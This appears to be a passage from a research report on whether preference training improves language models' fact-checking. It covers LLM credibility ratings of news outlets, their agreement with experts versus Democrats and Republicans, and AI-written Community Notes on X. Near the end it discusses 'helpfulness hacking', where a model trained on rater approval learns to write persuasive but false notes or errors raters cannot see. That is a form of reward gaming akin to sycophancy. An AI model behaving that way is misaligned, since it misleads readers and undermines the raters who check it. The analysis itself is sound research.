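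For 923 of the sites, the researchers also had credibility ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. The models called over 90% of the sites rated high reliable and over 90% of those rated low unreliable. Of the sites rated medium, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three quarters unreliable, while Gemini 1.5 Flash split them more evenly. Neither label is correct for a medium site, so this result mainly shows how credible a site must be for each model to call it reliable.

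The models did almost as well when Loru and colleagues gave them only the web addresses, without the homepages. Gemini's F1 score fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. A model that hasn't seen a site's content must be relying mostly on what it learned about the site in training. That could be the site's record, such as news coverage of a false story it published, or it could be NewsGuard's rating, and the test can't distinguish between the two. Using the record is legitimate, as a human expert would do the same, but recalling the rating is closer to having seen the answers in advance.

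A model is most likely to have learned about famous outlets. *LLMs left, right, and center* (2024) had GPT-4 label outlets' political bias from their web addresses alone. It starts from the hypothesis that accuracy depends on how often an outlet appears in the training data. If that is right, tests on national newspapers will overstate how well a model can rate new or obscure sites, where people most need help.

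### Untrained readers and the source of expert-like ratings

Loru and colleagues also compared a model with ordinary readers on 31 Italian news sites. They recruited 50 Italian adults and built a system based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both the adults and the system chose five criteria from a list of six, read a site's homepage and up to two articles, and decided whether the site was reliable.

The Gemini system rejected every unreliable site but also many reliable ones. The people's judgements had almost no relationship to NewsGuard's. The system and the people both ranked factual accuracy as the most important criterion. After that, the system prioritized disclosure of ownership, which people often ranked last. People gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing.

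The researchers conclude that models rely on word associations instead of reasoning in context. Part of their evidence is the keywords that models listed to justify their ratings. Models listed words such as "misinformation" and "conspiracy" for unreliable sites, and terms associated with right-leaning sites also appeared mostly among the keywords for unreliable sites. But a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its rating. The comparison with humans is also inconclusive, because the participants were untrained readers and not the professionals whose ratings the models resemble.

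Most people who compare chatbot replies are not professional raters of news outlets. If they judge news sites as the Italian participants in the experiment did, their preferences couldn't have taught a model to agree with NewsGuard. The agreement more likely comes from the text the model learned from before preference training, or from expert data that a developer added on purpose. This is speculative, since 50 people in one country are a small sample and chatbot raters rarely judge news sites.

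### Experts, Democrats and Republicans

Agreement with experts may also mean agreement with one political party. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) reports that most previous studies either compared models with experts or treated the public as a single group. One large study it cites, Yang and Menczer's *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models* (2025), focused mainly on English-language outlets and didn't systematically compare the models with different political groups.

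Wenzel Neves and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on 27 American and 20 German outlets. They took expert ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check and the American public's views from a 2025 YouGov survey in which 2,211 adults said how trustworthy they found each outlet. They asked each model every question 40 times, using two phrasings in both English and German, and averaged the answers.

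The table shows how closely pairs of raters agreed on the order of the American outlets, from most to least credible. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

| Rater | Experts | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Llama | 0.81 | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
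| Experts | – | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

The models' credibility ratings correlated strongly with the experts' ratings, moderately with Democrats', and not at all or slightly negatively with Republicans'. Their ratings of political bias correlated with those of both parties, at 0.72 to 0.76 for Democrats and 0.67 to 0.70 for Republicans, so the disagreement over credibility isn't about which outlets are on the left or the right.

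Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that the models' credibility ratings may appear to lean left even if the models have no political preference of their own. The experts' ratings also agree with Democrats and disagree with Republicans, so a model that simply followed the experts would seem to share that lean.

### Testing the explanation based on expert agreement

The correlations don't show that the models lean left beyond what their agreement with the experts would predict. If a model's ratings were the experts' ratings plus random errors, its correlation with each party would be roughly its correlation with the experts multiplied by the experts' correlation with that party. For Mixtral, this gives 0.84 × 0.72 = 0.60 with Democrats and 0.84 × −0.47 = −0.39 with Republicans. The actual correlations, 0.43 and −0.04, are both closer to zero. Mixtral's ratings therefore matched Democrats'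 ratings less closely than this estimate predicts, and the same is true of the other two models.

The models gave separate ratings for the two comparisons, but the check assumes they gave only one set. The researchers matched each prompt to the scale that the humans had used. The models rated "factual reporting" on six levels from very low to very high for the comparison with experts, and trustworthiness on YouGov's scale for the comparison with the public. These are different questions, since a reader might consider an outlet accurate but distrust its choice of stories.

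The answers must have differed substantially. Three rankings of the same outlets can't have just any combination of correlations. If a model's correlation with the experts is a, and the experts' correlation with independents is b, the lowest possible correlation between the model and independents is

ab − √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

For Mixtral, a is 0.84 and b is 0.77, so the minimum is about 0.30, but the reported figure is 0.08. The figures for Llama and GPT-OSS are also below their minimums. Unless there is an error in the data, each model must have ranked the outlets quite differently when asked about trustworthiness than when asked about factual reporting. The high agreement with experts and the low agreement with the public therefore come from different sets of ratings. A fair test would compare the same set with both the experts' and the public's ratings.

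The sample is also small, at 27 outlets. A correlation of 0.43 then has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.70, and a correlation of −0.04 has one of roughly −0.41 to 0.34. The paper marks a correlation of 0.23 as statistically significant and one of −0.47 as not, which can't be right if both are based on 27 outlets, so its significance markings don't help.

A bigger problem is the choice of American outlets. Media Bias/Fact Check gives a "high" rating for factual reporting to nine of the fourteen outlets it places left of centre and to none of the ten it places right of centre. Credibility and political lean are therefore almost impossible to separate in this sample. Based on the ratings listed in the paper, a rule that put every right-leaning outlet in a bottom group and every other outlet in a top group, regardless of accuracy, would have a correlation of about 0.69 with the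 experts. The models did better, but much of their agreement with the experts could come from lean alone.

The German outlets are a better test, because three of the eight right-leaning ones have high ratings and some left-leaning ones have poor ratings. The same crude rule would correlate with the experts' ratings at only about 0.26, while the models' correlations ranged from 0.86 to 0.93. This is good evidence that the models weren't just marking down right-leaning outlets, at least in Germany. The German results also fit the researchers' explanation less well, since Llama agreed slightly more with people on the liberal right than with either group on the left.

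Loru and colleagues' larger study suggests that agreement with experts isn't the full explanation. They took equal samples of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning sites that NewsGuard considered reliable, and the models wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often. Agreement with NewsGuard can't explain these errors, because in each one the model disagreed with NewsGuard. But the right-leaning sites may have been closer to the cutoff. If "reliable" means a score of at least 60 out of 100, and right-leaning sites typically scored 70 while the others scored 95, we would expect even a model with no political lean to wrongly reject more right-leaning sites. The researchers could test this by comparing sites with the same NewsGuard score.

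Even if the explanation is correct, it doesn't show why experts agree with Democrats. The outlets that Democrats trust may be more accurate, or experts and Democrats may share assumptions about what good journalism looks like. Hause Lin and colleagues found that six sets of expert ratings correlated highly, so the pattern probably isn't peculiar to Media Bias/Fact Check, but all six groups of raters could share the same assumptions. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require measuring outlets' errors directly, for example by checking a random sample of articles without telling the checkers who published them.

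### Signs that models had seen the ratings

GPT-OSS's explanations mentioned Media Bias/Fact Check or AllSides, a company that rates outlets' political bias, 1.8% of the time, compared with 0.04% for Llama's and none for Mixtral's. Wenzel Neves and colleagues take this as evidence that the training data for GPT-OSS and Llama included expert ratings, but they say they don't know how far the models' high correlations with experts depend on those ratings.

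How often a model names a rating organisation is a poor measure of how much it has memorised of the ratings. Mixtral never named one, but its credibility ratings of the American outlets correlated most strongly with the experts' ratings. It may have judged the outlets well from general knowledge, or absorbed the ratings without their source. A model can learn that a site is considered unreliable from thousands of comments that repeat the verdict without mentioning who first gave it.

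To test whether a model rates outlets from memory, researchers could pick outlets whose expert rating changed after the model's training data ended, for example because a new owner dismissed the fact-checking staff. If researchers supply recent articles and the model still gives the old rating, it is probably relying on memory. They could also invent a site, fill it with real articles from a known outlet and ask the model to rate both sites. The difference between the two ratings would show how much the outlet's name contributes.

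### Why finished models can't isolate preference training

None of these studies measured the models' scores before preference training, so we can't tell from them whether that training helped. For example, if a chat model's outlet ratings have a correlation of 0.84 with experts' ratings, preference training improved them if the earlier correlation was 0.60 but made them worse if it was 0.90. Outsiders can't measure the earlier scores for GPT-4o and Gemini because the developers haven't released the earlier versions. Meta released the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, but comparing it with the chat version would measure the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

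Comparing the results of different models can't isolate the effect of training on human preferences, because the models also differ in size, data and every other stage of training. The closest to a controlled pair is DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which share a base model and scored 0.25 and 0.31 on the PolitiFact claims. But R1's additional training was mainly for reasoning, and R1 also generates reasoning before it answers, so the difference in scores doesn't show the effect of preference training.

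Unknown training data are another obstacle, because Clymer and colleagues' results suggest that even a few fact-checks or outlet ratings among the training examples could explain a good score.

Memorised ratings make it hard to interpret even a comparison of a model before and after preference training. If a base model has memorised NewsGuard's rating of a site but gives it only half the time, training that makes its answers more consistent could raise its agreement with experts without improving its ability to assess an unfamiliar site. Training could also lower that agreement if it taught the model to treat calling a publisher unreliable as rude or risky. GPT-OSS initially left about 9% of the requests in the US-German study unanswered, and some of its refusals appeared to come from safety training. A study that drops such cases covers only the outlets the model rated.

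Finally, other influences are large enough that they could hide a modest effect of preference training. Web search raised GPT-4o's score on PolitiFact claims by 0.50. In Janiak and colleagues' experiment, preference training improved factual accuracy by only a few percentage points. A difference that small would not show up in a comparison between one company's search-enabled assistant and another's.

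### A comparison that would isolate it

Researchers could start with a single supervised fine-tuned model whose training data are public, such as OLMo or Tülu 3. They would search that data for fact-checks and outlet ratings the model could have memorised. They would then give one copy preference training on ordinary conversations, excluding any about news, politics or fact-checking. They would train another copy on the same pairs of replies, but with the preferred reply chosen at random, to show any effect of extra training that doesn't depend on people's preferences. Repeating each run several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

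The claims should be newer than the training data, so that no copy could have been trained on a verdict about them. Every copy would receive the same evidence, collected before any fact-checker had published a conclusion, and would assign a probability to each possible rating. Several professionals would rate each claim independently, so the researchers could measure both the model's accuracy and how well it predicts disagreement. Half of the claims would favor one political side and half the other, with equally strong evidence. The researchers would present each claim in three versions, one in which the user gives no opinion, one in which the user believes the claim and one in which the user doubts it.

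Suppose conduct training corrects 6.5% of a model's verdicts and makes another 3.5% wrong, for a net gain of 3 percentage points. The researchers would need about 870 claims to have an 80% chance of detecting this gain, so a few dozen wouldn't be enough.

To rate news outlets, each copy of the model would read a file of articles, corrections and ownership details, once with the outlet's name and once without it. The sample would contain equal numbers of good and bad outlets on the left and on the right, unlike the American sample in Wenzel Neves and colleagues' study. If conduct training changed the ratings only when the name was visible, the training would have changed how the model uses an outlet's reputation. If it also changed the ratings of unnamed outlets, it would have changed how the model judges journalism. The model could recognize a famous newspaper from distinctive articles, so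 some of the outlets should be too new to appear in the training data.

A university group with access to an open model could run this experiment, but the results might not apply to the much larger assistants most people use. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could run the same tests on their own models, since they have versions from before preference training that outsiders never see.

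## Field evidence from fact-checks rated by users

User ratings of fact-checks are direct training data for fact-checking, while preferences about chatbot replies have to carry over from a different task. The largest public collection of such ratings comes from Community Notes, a feature of the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. If training on these ratings didn't improve a model's fact-checks, we could expect little from training on preferences about ordinary chat.

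X began Community Notes as a pilot in January 2021, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted similar systems. Since September 2025, X has also accepted notes written by language models (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). People still do all the rating that decides which notes appear under posts.

### How the bridging algorithm scores a note

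X doesn't choose notes by majority vote. It uses a "bridging" algorithm, which favours notes that get good ratings from people who usually disagree. *Community Notes by X*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes the core of the algorithm. It codes the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts each one as a sum of four terms:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The global term μ is the same for every rating. The rater term, i_u, is higher for people who call most notes helpful. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint factor, f_u, by the note's viewpoint factor, f_n, so it raises the predicted rating when the two have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. The note term, i_n, is high when people rate a note as more helpful than their generosity and viewpoints would predict. X shows the note to everyone if i_n is high enough. The basic threshold in the explainer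 is 0.4, though X may have changed it since.

The algorithm estimates all these terms from the ratings alone, without data on anyone's politics, but the viewpoint factors run roughly from left (negative) to right (positive).

Suppose ten people rate each of two notes, and eight of the ten call each note helpful. For simplicity, let μ be 0.3, every rater term be 0, and the viewpoint factor be −1 for left-leaning raters and +1 for right-leaning ones.

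| | Left-leaning raters who said "helpful" | Right-leaning raters who said "helpful" | Average rating | Note's viewpoint factor | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.2 |

For note B, the terms have to add up to 1 for left-leaning raters (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5) and to 0 for right-leaning raters (0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5). X would show note A but not note B. Ordinary RLHF, which pools all the raters and amplifies the majority's choice, would not favor either note.

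Note B scores badly because most of its raters came from the side that liked it, and the algorithm corrects for that. The algorithm doesn't require both sides to like a note equally. A note liked by all five left-leaning raters and three of five right-leaning ones would also have a note term of 0.5. A separate rule blocks notes whose own viewpoint factor is too strong.

The real calculation also penalises large values, and it penalises the note term more heavily than the viewpoint factors. As a result, the algorithm explains as much of the ratings as it can by viewpoint before raising a note's score. The penalty also keeps scores low for notes with few ratings, and in practice a note needs about ten ratings to be shown. Outsiders can check the results because X publishes its code and data. *Request a Note* (2025) reproduced the algorithm and got the same status as X for 99.7% of notes.

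The algorithm infers each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, which recovers some of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, but only along one dimension. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) investigates whether the algorithm discards a second line of disagreement. If it does, a note could win support from both left and right while dividing people in some other way.

### Choosing among generated notes by predicted ratings

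*Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether these ratings could improve a language model's notes. It used the ratings to select notes, without training the model that wrote them. For each post, GPT-4o mini combined the volunteers' existing notes into 100 candidate notes. A second, much simpler model, developed with 2.1 million past ratings, then predicted how individual raters would respond to each candidate, given their rater terms and viewpoint factors.

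The researchers ran the predicted ratings of a randomly chosen jury through X's algorithm and kept the candidate with the highest note term. If the model gave a juror a 60% chance of saying "helpful", they drew that rating 60% of the time. Always using the most likely rating would have produced too many "helpful" votes and hidden disagreement among jurors. They also removed candidates that contained slanted language, speculation or links that weren't in the original notes.

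On 100 posts, participants preferred the selected note to the best existing one 75.2% of the time. Much of that advantage could come from GPT-4o mini's writing, so a second experiment compared the selected notes with summaries the same model wrote without the selection step. Participants found the selected notes more helpful 61.5% of the time, where 50% would mean that selection added nothing. The ratings therefore seem to have helped, although the filters for slanted language and speculation may account for some of the gain. Participants judged only helpfulness, so the experiment didn't establish whether the selected notes were more accurate.

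### A proposal to train on the ratings

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, went further and proposed training the language model that writes the notes. (They are a different team from the Li and colleagues who trained small models on Anthropic's conduct data.) They called the method reinforcement learning from community feedback, or RLCF. A reward model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a draft note. The developer would calculate the note term from these predicted ratings and use it as the reward.

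The reward differs from the one in standard RLHF. A draft that delighted one side and annoyed the other would earn less than one that both sides found fairly helpful, even if the delighted side had more raters. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no training. Some of its authors worked on Community Notes at X, so they were well placed to have the idea adopted.

They thought a model rewarded only for its predicted score would probably settle on one bland style that nobody objects to, so they suggested also rewarding notes that try a new style or approach. Kirk and colleagues measured this loss of variety in summaries after RLHF.

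### How raters received a prompted writer

The first detailed field test, described in Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), ran on X from November 2025 to January 2026 and used an AI writer that had not been trained on the ratings. Grok 4 Fast searched for evidence, then GPT-5 mini decided whether a post needed a note and wrote one. The researchers improved the prompts by reading the notes for recurring mistakes. Past ratings directly influenced the output only in a final check by ClaimOpinion, a small model that X trained on rating data to predict whether people will find a note helpful.

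The writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 notes people had written on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. The table shows the average share of "helpful" ratings that each kind of note received.

| Raters | Model's notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 80% | 68% |
| Neutral | 90% | 77% |
| Right-leaning | 73% | 67% |

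All three groups rated the model's notes higher on average, but the advantage varied more between groups than the table suggests. After adjusting for differences between individual notes and raters, it was about 10 points among left-leaning and neutral raters and only about 1 point among right-leaning raters. The researchers' main statistical model, which fits a curve to the raters' viewpoint factors, predicts that the advantage disappears at a factor of about 0.55, on the right, and that raters further right rate the human notes higher.

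Although users rated the model's notes higher, X showed 13.1% of them, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. Timing is part of the reason, because X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it. Where a post had both kinds of note, the human note usually came first, and human notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the model's. Among notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, X showed 21.6% of the model's and 22.8% of the human ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

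The cleanest comparison comes from people who rated both a model's note and a human note on the same post. They gave the two notes the same rating 71% of the time, preferred the model's 16% of the time and preferred the human one 13% of the time. Raters therefore liked the model's notes about as much as the volunteers', and perhaps slightly more. A model trained on the ratings would have to do better than this before we could credit that training. Like other tests of finished models, this comparison can't show how much general preference training contributed.

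The model's notes linked to sources rated slightly more credible than those in the human writers' notes. On Media Bias/Fact Check's scale for factual reporting, coded from 0 to 5, the model's sources averaged 3.5 and the human writers' 3.2. The combined expert ratings from Hause Lin and colleagues also favoured the model's sources. Many links had no rating, especially those to social media, and human writers linked to X more than four times as often as the model did. The model was also more likely to cite Snopes, a fact-checking site, which suggests that some of its success came from finding fact-checks that professionals had already done.

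### Why the platform-wide figures look better

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers every AI writer on the platform from September 2025 to March 2026, and its results look much more favourable. The 24 active accounts wrote 31,464 notes. X showed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. R Street, a think tank that opposes European-style regulation of content moderation, concludes that AI notes are of higher quality than human ones.

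The choice of posts probably explains much of the difference. People can write a note on anything, and many of their notes are about cryptocurrency scams. AI writers work from posts that users have already flagged as possibly needing a note. In Li and Bakker's study, where people and the model wrote about the same set of posts, X showed 18.0% of the human notes, the same rate that R Street found for AI notes. The exact match is a coincidence, since the two datasets cover overlapping but different periods, but the similar rates suggest that human notes do about as well as AI notes on the same kinds of posts.

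R Street also calculated how often notes succeeded among those that received a final verdict, which leaves out the many that never got enough ratings. The success rate was 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human ones. By the same measure, the rates were 92% and 81% in Li and Bakker's data, so the gap shrinks by about half when the posts are more alike. Raters still seem to reject AI notes less often.

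R Street couldn't find out who ran most of the accounts or which models they used, so its data can't show whether training on ratings made any difference. One developer, Nathan Young, described his system in *World's First AI Community Note*, where he listed writing with user-submitted feedback as a future improvement.

### X's own trained writer

X has since built a writer that learns from the ratings, called the Community Writer. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, describe its two writing models. CN Grok is a version of Grok with extra training on Community Notes data, including what people had previously found helpful. The other model, Grok 4.20, relies on a detailed prompt. Miller and colleagues don't disclose how the company trained CN Grok, so we can't tell whether it used reinforcement learning or rewarded agreement across viewpoints, as RLCF would.

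In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, while using only 22% of raters' ratings. Its notes have to pass the same human ratings as everyone else's, but these figures don't measure the effect of training CN Grok. Before either model writes, another model usually picks out the posts most likely to get a helpful note. Several filters then reject weak drafts, including one that was itself trained to predict helpfulness. After submission, the system deletes notes that get poor early ratings, sometimes after only three. Any of these steps could raise the success rate and save raters' time, even if CN Grok wrote no better than an ordinary model.

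The system did make a better test possible. When both models produced a note that passed the filters, it normally submitted only CN Grok's, but on a random 10% of posts it could submit both. The ratings of those pairs could show whether raters preferred the trained model's notes, but Miller and colleagues don't report the comparison. It would still be imperfect, because the two models had different prompts and the filters had already removed their weaker drafts. X could fix both problems by giving the models the same prompt and comparing unfiltered notes. Professional fact-checkers could then rate the notes' accuracy without knowing which model wrote each one.

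### Approval and accuracy

Training on the ratings might make notes more popular without making them more accurate. Cross-party approval can fail as a measure of accuracy if raters approve inaccurate notes or don't approve accurate ones.

The evidence on approved notes is mostly reassuring. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which 97% of the notes examined about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports less favourable results for health notes, with its checking system disagreeing with raters' "helpful" verdicts 11.7% of the time over relevance and 14.0% over correctness. Two experts reviewed these cases and found notes that misread their sources, cited sources that didn't support them or claimed too much. The paper suggests that raters often reward fluent writing over factual rigour, a weakness similar to one in Anthropic's reward model.

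Both results concern health, where authoritative sources are easier to find than for most political claims. They also provide little evidence about notes written by models, and none of the three field studies of AI writers had experts check whether the notes were true. Raters in Li and Bakker's study could tag a note as incorrect when they criticised it, and they did so about equally often for the model's notes (24%) and human ones (23%). But a rater who hasn't followed the links may not notice a mistake.

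The worry about accurate notes that never appear rests partly on a figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. *Community Notes* (2025) reports the group's finding that 74% of accurate notes correcting election misinformation didn't win enough agreement to be shown. In R Street's data, about 91% of all human notes don't appear, mostly because they never reach a verdict, so the accurate election notes may have done better than average. But the two figures come from different periods, and neither measures how many accurate notes failed because one side disliked them.

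A model trained on the bridging score could still learn to avoid blunt corrections. Suppose one note says that a claim about election fraud is false, and 95% of left-leaning raters but only 25% of right-leaning raters call it helpful. With equal numbers of raters on each side, the same simplified formula gives it a note term of 0.3. A softer note that quotes an official figure without saying the claim is false might get 75% from both sides and a note term of 0.45. The softer note scores higher, although the blunt one answers the reader's question better. Bridging also doesn't protect against misconceptions that both sides share.

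User approval is a better guide to whether a post needs a note at all. R Street found that "note not needed" was the most common complaint about AI notes, appearing in 50.6% of their "not helpful" ratings, compared with 42.4% for human notes. The models often corrected jokes or details irrelevant to a post's point. In one case, a model correctly identified the origin of a meme character but missed that the post was a joke. These ratings could teach a model to leave such posts alone, which a fact-checker's verdict on the claim wouldn't do.

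### Who does the rating

Community Notes raters are volunteers, so they may differ from the public and from X's other users. *Community Notes by X* cites research that found most raters in the 2021 pilot were extremely partisan when they rated notes. The bridging algorithm addresses this partisanship fairly well, since it estimates each rater's lean and corrects for it. The pool of raters is also much broader than those used in early conduct training, with over 42,000 in Li and Bakker's data alone.

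The correction works only for differences that the algorithm can detect. If people who volunteer to rate notes are unusually fond of links to official sources, whatever their politics, the algorithm will count that preference as general agreement. Some raters are also much more active than others. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) draws on 18.2 million ratings from about 734,000 people, or 25 each on average, and its title suggests that those who rate far more than that affect the system's stability. *Two Fault Lines* raises the further problem that small language communities may have too few raters on one side for any note to qualify.

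X's rules also encourage raters to anticipate the consensus. According to *Community Notes by X*, the algorithm drops people whose ratings too rarely match the final outcome, and new members must predict several outcomes correctly before they can write notes. These rules help keep out careless or malicious raters, but they could also remove people who are right when the majority is wrong. A model trained on the remaining ratings would be learning from data that shows less disagreement than there really was.

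### Learning to please the raters

Li and colleagues warned in their RLCF proposal that a model trained to raise its helpfulness score might become very good at writing persuasive but false notes, a problem they called "helpfulness hacking". It resembles sycophancy, except that the model learns to please a population of raters instead of the person it is talking to. The danger would grow as models got better at finding apparent evidence for almost any claim.

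Li and colleagues' main safeguard is that people keep control of which notes appear. Human raters can reject a note that a reward model wrongly scored highly, which gives some protection. This protection is weaker against errors that raters can't see, because training would favour those errors. They therefore also suggest giving raters AI assistance, such as one model that attacks a note and its sources while another defends them.

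Developers can also check parts of a note without asking whether people like it. The Community Writer compares screenshots of a post's images with the sources a note cites. It rejects notes that claim a picture is old or out of context unless a cited source contains the same picture. A developer could build such checks into the training data, much as Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt their DPO pairs to favour faithful summaries. Each example would pair an accurate note with an equally polished one that contains a factual error, so that neither note would be preferred for its style.

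Written criticism may be more useful than a rating because it can identify what is wrong. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and revises it after volunteers rate it and suggest changes. Keith Coleman, who leads the product at X, told Engadget that this could also make models smarter through "continuous learning from community feedback" (*X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*, 2026). In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied the revisions, which change the note but not the model.

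Across 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts, Grok was most likely to adopt suggestions that corrected a fact or added context, and it rarely adopted subjective opinions about whether a post deserved a note. Helpfulness scores rose most after suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim. The most useful feedback was therefore often about substance, which is encouraging, though the scores still measure approval. Collaborative notes nevertheless reached the public less often than notes written by people or models alone, largely because too few volunteers took part.
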